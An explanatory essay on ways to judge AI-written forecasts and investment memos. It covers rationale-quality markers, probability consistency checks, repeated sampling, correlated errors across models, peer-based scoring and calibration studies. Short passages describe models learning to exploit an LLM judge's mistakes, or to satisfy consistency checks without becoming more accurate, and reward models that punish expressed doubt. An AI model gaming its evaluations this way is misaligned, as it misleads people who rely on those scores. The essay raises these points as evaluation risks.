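The composite is a very weak guide to the accuracy of a single forecast. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.19, which squares to 0.036, so it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. If both measures followed a bell curve and two forecasts were drawn at random, the one with the higher composite would be more accurate about 56% of the time. The figure would be 52% with the older text analysis, and 67% with two forecasters instead of two forecasts. These last three figures are rough because forecast accuracy doesn't really follow a bell curve.

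Much of the weakness is due to luck, because even a well-judged probability can score badly on a single event. When Karvetski and colleagues predicted each season from the one before, a forecaster's past accuracy correlated at 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly below the composite's 0.16. Over a whole season, much of the luck averages out, and past accuracy was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55 for the composite. If AI systems are similar, an investor who has a system's track record should give that record more weight than the average quality of the system's arguments.

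The composite is most useful at the bottom of the scale. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. In the lowest group, the average Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's. The gap was only 0.04 by the third group, and accuracy improved only slightly over the remaining six. The pattern for forecasters was similar but less extreme.

So an investor could use such a score to reject memos. A memo that reduces the merger to a single cause and calls success certain should probably go back for more work. But if two competent memos disagree about the merger, the one with the higher score is hardly more likely to be right. Similarly, when the researchers pooled forecasts, keeping only the ten with the best-scoring rationales out of thirty did little to improve the median forecast.

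The higher correlation, 0.51, comes from comparing many people, each with a score averaged over at least ten rationales. The equivalent for AI would compare many systems, each with many scored memos, so the figure can't be applied to a single system, even one that has written hundreds of memos and received high marks for them.

### Readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated some of each other's rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, using a checklist from their training. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast.

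The ratings followed length much more closely, correlating at 0.62 with the square root of the word count (the square root reduces the influence of a few very long texts). A rationale's length had almost no correlation with forecast accuracy (−0.03 in the rated rationales and less than 0.01 in absolute value in the full set), although people who generally wrote more were somewhat better forecasters (a correlation of 0.24). Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of poor accuracy when the researchers considered all the markers together.

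This should worry anyone who reads AI-written analysis, because an LLM can produce ten pages almost as cheaply as one.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters. They saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the forecaster's probability, which it needed for the marker with the largest weight. The researchers had also fitted the composite to predict accuracy, but nobody had adjusted the human ratings that way. In the 2025 study, people rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts, and these ratings did slightly better than the composite on single forecasts. They also correlated with length, at 0.53. Human judgement of an argument has some value, but an investor impressed by a memo should ask how much of that impression comes from its length.

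### Do the markers work on AI-written text?

The four studies by Karvetski and colleagues used rationales from human forecasters, so they can't show whether judging the written reasoning works for AI-written analyses. The tournament rationales were also short, with a median of 35 words. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the markers work outside forecasting.

Some of the markers that best fit an AI-written memo were too rare among people to test. These include splitting a question into parts and combining the answers, giving a confidence level for each point in an argument, and assessing the credibility of a source. The merger memo gives a probability for each of its four steps, but the composite does not include these probabilities, and nobody can tell from these data whether such a layout is a good sign.

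There is also reason to expect the link with accuracy to be weaker for AI. A person who mentions a base rate has probably taken the trouble to look one up, and people who do that may be better forecasters in other ways too. But an LLM can add a paragraph about base rates to any memo with almost no effort, so the paragraph may not indicate how carefully the system handled the rest.

Researchers could test this with data from Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from prediction-market questions. Each model gives its probabilities and a short rationale. By October 2025 the benchmark had 1,367 resolved events. An evaluator could score the rationales with the sixty markers and check whether the correlation of 0.19 appears there too. Every model gets the same news sources and market prices, so a better rationale could not simply be the result of a better search.

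In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded AI-written reasoning, though on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and common sense. They sampled sixteen reasoning chains per question from each of nine small open models and ranked the chains by the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities of the least likely words in each chain. They then graded a sample from the most confident 10%, because deployed systems often choose their output by confidence.

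The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each chain from one to five on four qualities: internal consistency, logical flow, the usefulness of each step, and grounding in the facts of the question. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average, rescaled to 0 to 100. Ten people also graded 500 samples without seeing the judge's scores. The two sets of grades were within one point of each other 78% of the time, a lenient test on a five-point scale, and their rank correlation was 0.73.

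The reasoning scores often did not match accuracy. The most accurate model got 73.5% of answers right but ranked seventh for reasoning, while a model that got 42.9% right ranked second. Two other models were about equally accurate on their most confident reasoning chains, at 79% and 77%, but scored 70 and 89 for reasoning. The lower-scoring model often reached the right answer and then kept repeating itself.

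Pathak and colleagues see such gaps as evidence that accuracy does not measure something important. Their view has some support, since models with better reasoning scores on one benchmark tended to be more accurate on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. But repetition after a correct answer is mainly a problem of presentation. If two systems are equally accurate and their scores differ by 19 points because of repetition, that difference is of little use to an investor who wants to know whether a conclusion is right.

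A bigger obstacle for memos is that the judge received the correct answer along with each chain, whereas nobody can know today whether the shares will beat the index. Without the answer, the judge has to decide whether the argument is plausible, and the human raters in the tournament did that badly.

### Can a model learn to display the markers?

If a developer told the system to cite a base rate, discuss an alternative, avoid sounding certain, and match its wording to the probability it gives, the composite score would probably rise, even though the system would have no more information about the regulator. The marker with the largest weight is especially easy to satisfy, since the system can pick a number first and then choose words that fit it.

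The instructions might also improve forecasts, because a system that has to cite a base rate may take it into account. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need to vary the markers deliberately and measure accuracy.

The tournament included an experiment of roughly this kind. The organisers gave a randomly chosen group of forecasters training in probability, which covered comparing similar cases, averaging estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. After allowing for length, their rationales still scored higher on statistical reasoning, use of facts and good forecasting practice. Their forecasts were not significantly more accurate. They were ahead by a fair margin in one season, but chance alone would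 produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

The sample was so small that the study could have missed a useful improvement in accuracy, so the training may well have helped. But the training raised the markers much more clearly than it raised accuracy, and the participants were trying to forecast well, with nobody grading them on the markers.

Training a model to get a high composite score would put much more pressure on the markers, because it would favour whatever wording the LLM judge rewards, including wording that exploits the judge's mistakes. The judge does make mistakes. When the researchers had GPT-4o score each marker in a separate request, it found a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 out of 500 cases, far more than when it scored all sixty markers together. Overall, only 60% of its scores were the same under both methods.

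The Filtered Reasoning Score has a similar weakness. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive text can inflate their measure of confidence. They consider this tolerable because the score is used to evaluate models, not to train them. But they also suggest that it might later serve as a training target, which would remove their reason for tolerating the weakness.

None of the four marker studies included a model that had been through such training, so the figure of 0.19 may not hold for models that have. An evaluator could keep the markers secret from developers, but many of the markers are standard advice that will already be in a model's training data. It is safer to check the markers against new outcomes whenever the model changes. For a memo with a 12-month conclusion, that means waiting a year, and avoiding that wait was one of the main reasons for judging the reasoning.

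## The case for measures that need no known outcome

An investor who can't wait a year for the outcome can still check today whether the system's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the investor opens a new session and asks for the probability that the merger completes by 31 December and the cost savings then reach their target, and the system outputs 65%. The memo gave a 72% probability of completion and a 70% probability of the savings given completion, which together imply 50.4%. The investor therefore knows, before the regulator decides, that the three numbers can't all be right.

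An evaluator can look for such contradictions in a model released yesterday, or in forecasts about 2050, without judging whether an argument sounds good. When probabilities contradict each other, some other set of probabilities would earn a better total score however events turn out. Unstable answers are a similar warning. If a system recommends the shares on Monday and advises against them on Tuesday, with no news in between, the investor has little reason to trust either memo.

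### How a consistency check works

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test with four steps:

1. They collected yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold, and had an LLM write others from news articles.
2. GPT-4o combined these into groups with a known logical relation, such as a question and its opposite. Another LLM call rejected groups that did not fit the relation.
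3. They put each question to the forecaster separately.
4. They measured how badly the answers in each group broke the laws of probability.

They used ten relations. Here are four of them, with invented answers that break each one:

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The regulator clears the merger: 0.8. It does not: 0.3 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Clearance: 0.8. The shares beat the index: 0.75. Both: 0.5 |
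| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Completion: 0.72. Savings given completion: 0.7. Both: 0.65 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by how likely B is | Clearance: 0.8. Clearance if the government changes: 0.7. If it does not: 0.6 |

The conjunction rule only sets a range, so it is easier to satisfy than the conditional rule, which requires an exact match. The system's 0.65 for completion and savings together would satisfy the conjunction rule's upper limit because it is below the 0.72 for completion, but it does not meet the conditional rule.

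### Pricing the contradiction

Paleka and colleagues compare violations of different rules with an arbitrage measure. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as market prices and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. They assume that prices move as the trader buys and sells, because at fixed prices the trader could bet without limit. Moving a price from *p* to *p*′ earns the trader ln(*p*′/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. A conditional bet is void if its condition fails.

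For the conditional check, that profit is

−2 ln(√(*xy*) + √((1 − *x*)(1 − *y*))),

where *x* is the probability implied by the two steps and *y* is the one the system gives directly. With *x* = 0.504 and *y* = 0.65, the profit is 0.022, or about 2.2 cents. The trader earns it by moving completion from 0.72 to 0.76, savings given completion from 0.70 to 0.76, and both together from 0.65 to 0.58.

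| What happens | Completion bet | Savings bet | Bet on both | Total (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger completes, savings reach target | +5.7 | +8.1 | −11.6 | +2.2 |
| Merger completes, savings fall short | +5.7 | −22.0 | +18.5 | +2.2 |
| Merger does not complete | −16.3 | void | +18.5 | +2.2 |

The total is also the amount by which the trader's three probabilities beat the system's on the logarithmic score, added over the three questions.

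Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a trader could earn from a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The guaranteed profit from the system's answers is more than twice that threshold. But the failure doesn't show which number is wrong. The 65% would fit if the probability of completion were 0.93, or if the probability of the savings were 0.90. The system reached 0.504 in smaller steps, but that doesn't make it correct.

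### Does incoherence go with inaccuracy?

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on eight LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, using different prompts. They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on questions that resolved after its training data ended. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

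| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase (same question, new wording) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks are the most informative on both sets of questions, probably in part because they are hard to pass by being vague. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

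Better models tend to be better at everything, so even an exam that doesn't involve forecasting can correlate with forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues report that error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks together did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49, which makes those correlations less impressive. The two-event conditional check did much better than the exam, at 0.92, though that figure is rough because there were so few forecasters.

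The models in that study are now outdated, but a later test found the same pattern. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed each model 60 days of returns for the unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 logically related events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. They also measured incoherence by a guaranteed betting profit, but their measure is easier to interpret. It is the smallest *d* such that the whole set can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most *d*.

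The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the differences in accuracy were tiny. All fifteen Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while average incoherence varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So a coherence ranking may put two systems in the right order without showing whether the difference in accuracy matters to an investor. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would make them look both coherent and accurate, but the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that this had little effect.

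Researchers can test coherence on questions that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used such questions to test a small model before and after training it on the outcomes of about 50,000 forecasting questions. Its arbitrage violations fell by 44%, although the training rewarded only accuracy and calibration. This is better evidence that coherence and accuracy are linked than a comparison of different models, because the same model improved on both. Nobody will know until 2028 whether its long-range forecasts also became more accurate.

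Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. Average incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, compared with 0.002 for the next day in their main test of GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator can therefore measure coherence at any horizon, but all the evidence that coherence is associated with accuracy comes from questions that resolved soon after they were asked.

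### Coherent and wrong

A contradiction proves that something in an analysis is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the analysis is right. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a belief that is perfectly coherent. A forecaster could also be coherent in every detail while predicting that a regulator will clear a merger it intends to block.

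Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. This suggests that coherence alone does not make forecasts accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with news search, on ForecastBench questions. It still contradicted itself often. They compared several repairs:

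| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the numbers to a nearby coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| LLM without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Small LLM trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

A partition violation occurs when the probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to 1. Two repairs removed every measured contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model produced the most accurate forecasts, though it left some contradictions in place. It was given the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions, and when Yuan and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain seems to have come from weighing the evidence again, prompted by the contradictions.

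A repair can do harm even though the trader in the earlier table profits whatever happens, because that profit is guaranteed only on the three bets together. If the merger completes and the savings arrive, changing the forecast from 0.65 to 0.58 makes it worse, and that forecast may be the only one the investor cares about.

A system can also appear coherent because of how the evaluator asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one request, its incoherence fell almost to zero. This may also explain a more favourable result from Prophet Arena, where Yang and colleagues found that most LLMs did very well on two simple consistency measures. They compared probabilities for outcomes of the same event, which are easier to keep consistent than answers from separate sessions. The numbers in a memo written in one pass are also easier to keep consistent,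 so their agreement is weak evidence. An evaluator should ask for related probabilities in fresh sessions, as the investor did with the 65%.

Those sessions should also be free of hints. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence rose when the person asking added that they felt optimistic about the stock, or that their gut said 70%. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning raised it. Results also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average negation violation of 0.293 for one open model when the probability was taken from its first output token, and 0.122 when the same model wrote the number out. A comparison between two systems is fair only if the evaluator questions both in the same way.

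Finally, developers may start training for coherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing incoherence during training. That might make models more useful, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary look for new checks that the model is likely to fail.

### Asking the same question again

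An evaluator can also ask an LLM the same question many times. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so separate runs can reach different conclusions. If 19 of 20 runs recommend the merger shares, the recommendation is stable, but if only 11 do, the recommendation an investor gets from a single run depends largely on chance.

Counting works for "buy" or "pass", but not for free text, where two runs can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are: it is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share. Suppose ten runs name the main risk to the merger, and six name the regulator, three the financing and one a rival bidder. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all ten named the same risk. If a program treated each of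 the ten wordings as a different answer, it would report 2.30 in both cases. The method depends on the grouping, which is harder for a page of strategic argument than for a name or a date. (Some researchers instead look for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal activations.)

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single pieces of evidence. Its system asks an LLM how one piece of evidence bears on a forecast, can repeat the question several times, and gives the evidence less weight if the answers disagree. For the merger memo, repeating the question might show that the system gives inconsistent answers about what a lender's statement implies, even if its overall recommendation never changes.

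Stability has the same limitation as coherence, since a system can repeat a mistake every time. In the stock-return experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs for 95% of the questions. But its answers to related questions contradicted each other, which an evaluator would have missed by only repeating questions.

### Uncertainty that falls step by step

Repeated sampling can also show how a conclusion forms. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 300 school mathematics problems in written steps. After each step, Zhao had the model finish the solution five times and calculated the entropy of the final answers. Zhao classed a chain of steps as steadily converging if this entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next.

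Entropy fell steadily in 221 of the 300 reasoning chains, and 68.8% of those ended in the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy did not predict accuracy. A model that becomes much more certain may have settled on a wrong answer, whereas a rise in entropy partway through can mean that one step conflicts with another.

The size of the gap is uncertain. It averaged only 9.1 percentage points when Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and was 11.5 points (93.2% against 81.7%) on the full set of 1,319 problems. Overall accuracy on the full set was about 90%, compared with 63% in the smaller run, so the two runs must have differed in more than size. The gap was 33.3 points on a harder mathematics test and 34.7 points with a model from another company, Mistral. Steadily converging chains were more accurate in every test, but 69 of the 221 in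 the main experiment were still wrong. Zhao recommends the measure as a low-computation way to pick out answers for a second look, and notes that a simple vote among three or five complete solutions can do slightly better.

Mathematics has two features that a merger memo lacks. Its answers are single numbers, so a program can tell whether two runs agree. More importantly, the problem determines the answer, so good reasoning should end in near-certainty. A good analysis of a merger with a 75% chance of success should end at 75%. It may become less certain along the way, for instance by moving from 90% to 75% after considering the loan terms. Zhao's measure could penalise that step, although it is useful to the investor. Runs that steadily converge on "buy" might mean that the evidence is strong, or that each paragraph commits the model further to what it has already written. Researchers would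 need to test the measure on resolved forecasts before anyone used it on memos.

### When several models agree

Asking models from different companies can help catch mistakes that one model repeats across its answers, but only to the extent that the models don't share those mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time. If each model is also wrong on 60% of the questions the other gets wrong, the figure falls to 76%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%.

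*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because when these models agree on an answer marked wrong, they may be right. Still, the overlap suggests that an investor can't make errors independent simply by choosing the best model from each company.

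A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a stronger effect in a professional field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. Weak models in the group probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

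In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlation is weaker evidence of shared faults than it appears, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any surprise counts as a shared error. For example, if two good forecasters each state 0.7 or 0.8 at random, independently of each other, for events that each have a true probability of 0.75, their errors correlate at 0.99 even though their misjudgements are unrelated. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These are older models without news search, so the size of that bias may not apply to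 current systems.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. If a second LLM approves the memo's view of the financing, its approval may partly reflect the same misunderstanding. Disagreement is more informative. If one model gives the merger a 90% chance of completion and another gives it 50%, at least one estimate is badly off, and the investor knows to investigate the difference.

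### Scoring forecasters against each other

All the measures so far are meant to detect signs of trouble. Peer-based scoring is an attempt to score a forecaster by using other people's answers in place of the outcome.

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method called Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 analysts are asked whether the buyer's management is strong enough to run both businesses. Every analyst predicts that 25 will say no, but 40 do. "No" scores ln(40/25) = 0.47, and "yes" scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the split.

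The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An analyst who doubts the management will expect more doubters than other analysts do, so to that analyst "no" seems the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Honest answers then give the best expected score, provided that the group is large, its members start from the same background beliefs, and everyone else is honest too. Even then, the method rewards honest answers whether or not they are true, and 100 honest analysts can all misjudge a management team. The method is also poorly suited to 100 runs of one LLM, because the runs have no private knowledge.

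In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2021, each forecaster predicts the forecasts of another capable group. The method rests on the assumptions that the other group is accurate and that forecasters who can't communicate have no better way to predict each other than to work out the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to different incentives. Those paid for predicting superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no such incentive. They spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those paid according to real outcomes, and were only slightly less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

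In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. That question is partly counterfactual, like the claim that the target would have lost its largest customer without the merger. For such a claim, an evaluator could compare the system's probability with the median of a panel of good forecasters.

It is less clear how closely such a score tracks accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 and predicted each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who did so worst put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The people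 who understood the other side best may also have made better forecasts. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the group's will find the group easier to predict. The tournament's data can't separate these explanations, and nobody can score the extinction forecasts until 2100.

The usefulness of reciprocal scoring for AI systems depends on the choice of panel. Copies of one model would predict each other almost perfectly, so they would score very well even on their shared mistakes. A human panel avoids this, but a system then loses points for correctly disagreeing with the panel. A human panel is also independent only if its members don't rely on the same AI systems. Spiro looked for such influence in Metaculus forecasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT and found no clear sign. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting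 an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the later forecasts dated from early 2023, when few forecasters had used an LLM for more than a few months.

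## Whether AI systems' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Whether an investor can simply believe the merger memo's 75% depends on the system's calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is enough for picking the best five of twenty mergers, but deciding how much money to put into one of them also requires calibration.

A system can overstate its confidence and still rank its answers well by how likely they are to be right. Sarfati and colleagues tested a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters on questions drawn from the news. It was right 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. If the same pattern held for share recommendations, a stated confidence of 75% would mean worse than even odds of being right. Below 0.5, the model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated, and a probe of its internal activations halved the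 overall calibration error. The model's AUROC was about 0.76, so answers given with higher confidence were usually more likely to be right. On questions from another news source, Al Jazeera, the AUROC fell to 0.587, which is close to chance.

### How human feedback changed the numbers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The study measured confidence by the probability that a model assigned internally to each option.

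Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It looked very miscalibrated. They weren't surprised, since such training pushes a model towards whatever output earns the most reward. Adjusting a single number, called the temperature, largely fixed the problem on several tests. On a question with two options, their temperature of 2.5 lowers 95% confidence to 76%, because odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to the power 1/2.5, or about 3.2 to 1. On such questions the adjustment keeps confidence levels in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. They warned that heavier training might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that the size of the distortion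 varied and got better results by predicting a separate temperature for each word or word fragment.

The reader of a memo sees only the written number, not these internal probabilities. This may matter little, because *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's written probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its internal ones, even after a temperature correction.

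Training on human feedback can also discourage a model from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during this training. It scored plain answers at 4.0, answers with an expression of certainty at 0.8, and answers with an expression of doubt at −1.9. A model trained on these scores would learn to state answers without saying how sure it is. The reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open project, so the result doesn't show what happened in the training of any commercial model.

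### Overconfidence about future events

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Nel instructed each model to answer yes or no, state its confidence, and be calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
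|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, though Claude Opus 4.5 was only slightly overconfident on average. A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 60% of the time, so the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look.

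The models' stated confidence was also not much higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Claude's average confidence was 71% on the questions it got wrong, which implies about 75% on those it got right. A perfectly calibrated forecaster using the same spread of confidence levels would have shown a difference of about ten points instead of four. For the other models, the difference was between two and seven points.

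Nel's more dramatic results are doubtful. The study reports that GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, had by far the worst calibration (an ECE of 0.395) and that four of the five models did worse than the base rate. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and Nel scored the answers on that basis. But GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% on all but one of the 300 questions. If these had been probabilities of "yes", it would have been predicting "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in "no". The averages in the table are nearly the same under either interpretation.

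An investor can face the same ambiguity. If a memo advises against buying a stock and adds "confidence: 75%", the 75% might be the chance that the shares will lag the index or the chance that they will beat it.

For quantities in a memo, such as the size of the cost savings, a system can also give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. The models could search about 320,000 older articles. The share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even the best model missed about twice as often as the 10% expected of 90% intervals.

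Coverage alone is easy to game, because a range from zero to infinity never misses. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used a proper scoring rule for intervals. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside, and lower is better. Suppose the memo predicts savings of $80–120 million and they come to $70 million. The score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, whereas a range of $60–140 million would have scored 80. (The benchmark applies the formula to logarithms, so that questions with huge answers don't swamp the rest.)

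All the models tended to give wider ranges where their estimates turned out to be further off, so the width of a range gave some indication of the question's difficulty. Coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value, was above 80% for most models when the answer lay between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt asked for 90%, and 68.2% when the prompt named no level. This is a reason for an investor to be especially wary of a memo that gives a "likely range" without a probability.

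Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the answers used for scoring. A program took both the questions and the answers from news articles, and a wrong answer would make a good interval count as a miss. But such errors would have to be very common to explain a gap of 11 to 28 points.

A more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. Qin and Andriushchenko found better coverage in newer generations of the same company's models. But in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading systems made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration.

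### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this setting for four models. They again asked for 90% intervals, but gave the models background information instead of a search tool.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
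| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

More reasoning improved calibration in three of the four models, and GPT-5.1's decline at high effort is small enough to be due to chance. ConfidenceBench also found that calibration generally improved with more reasoning effort.

Other results go the opposite way. *Beyond Calibration* asked models for their confidence before and after solving a problem. The later figure was often more accurate, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) had models judge whether texts were safe and whether answers matched their sources. Reasoning raised overall accuracy but also pushed confidence towards 0 or 1, including on mistakes. In one case, a model's probability that a harmless text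 was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. With false alarms limited to 1%, a safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation of how a model's confidence can outgrow its accuracy. If a model settles on a hypothesis at the start and never abandons it, everything it writes afterwards builds on that hypothesis. The model's confidence rises as supporting statements accumulate, but the chance that the hypothesis is right stays the same because the hypothesis hasn't changed. A memo that opens with "buy" and then lists reasons would fit this description.

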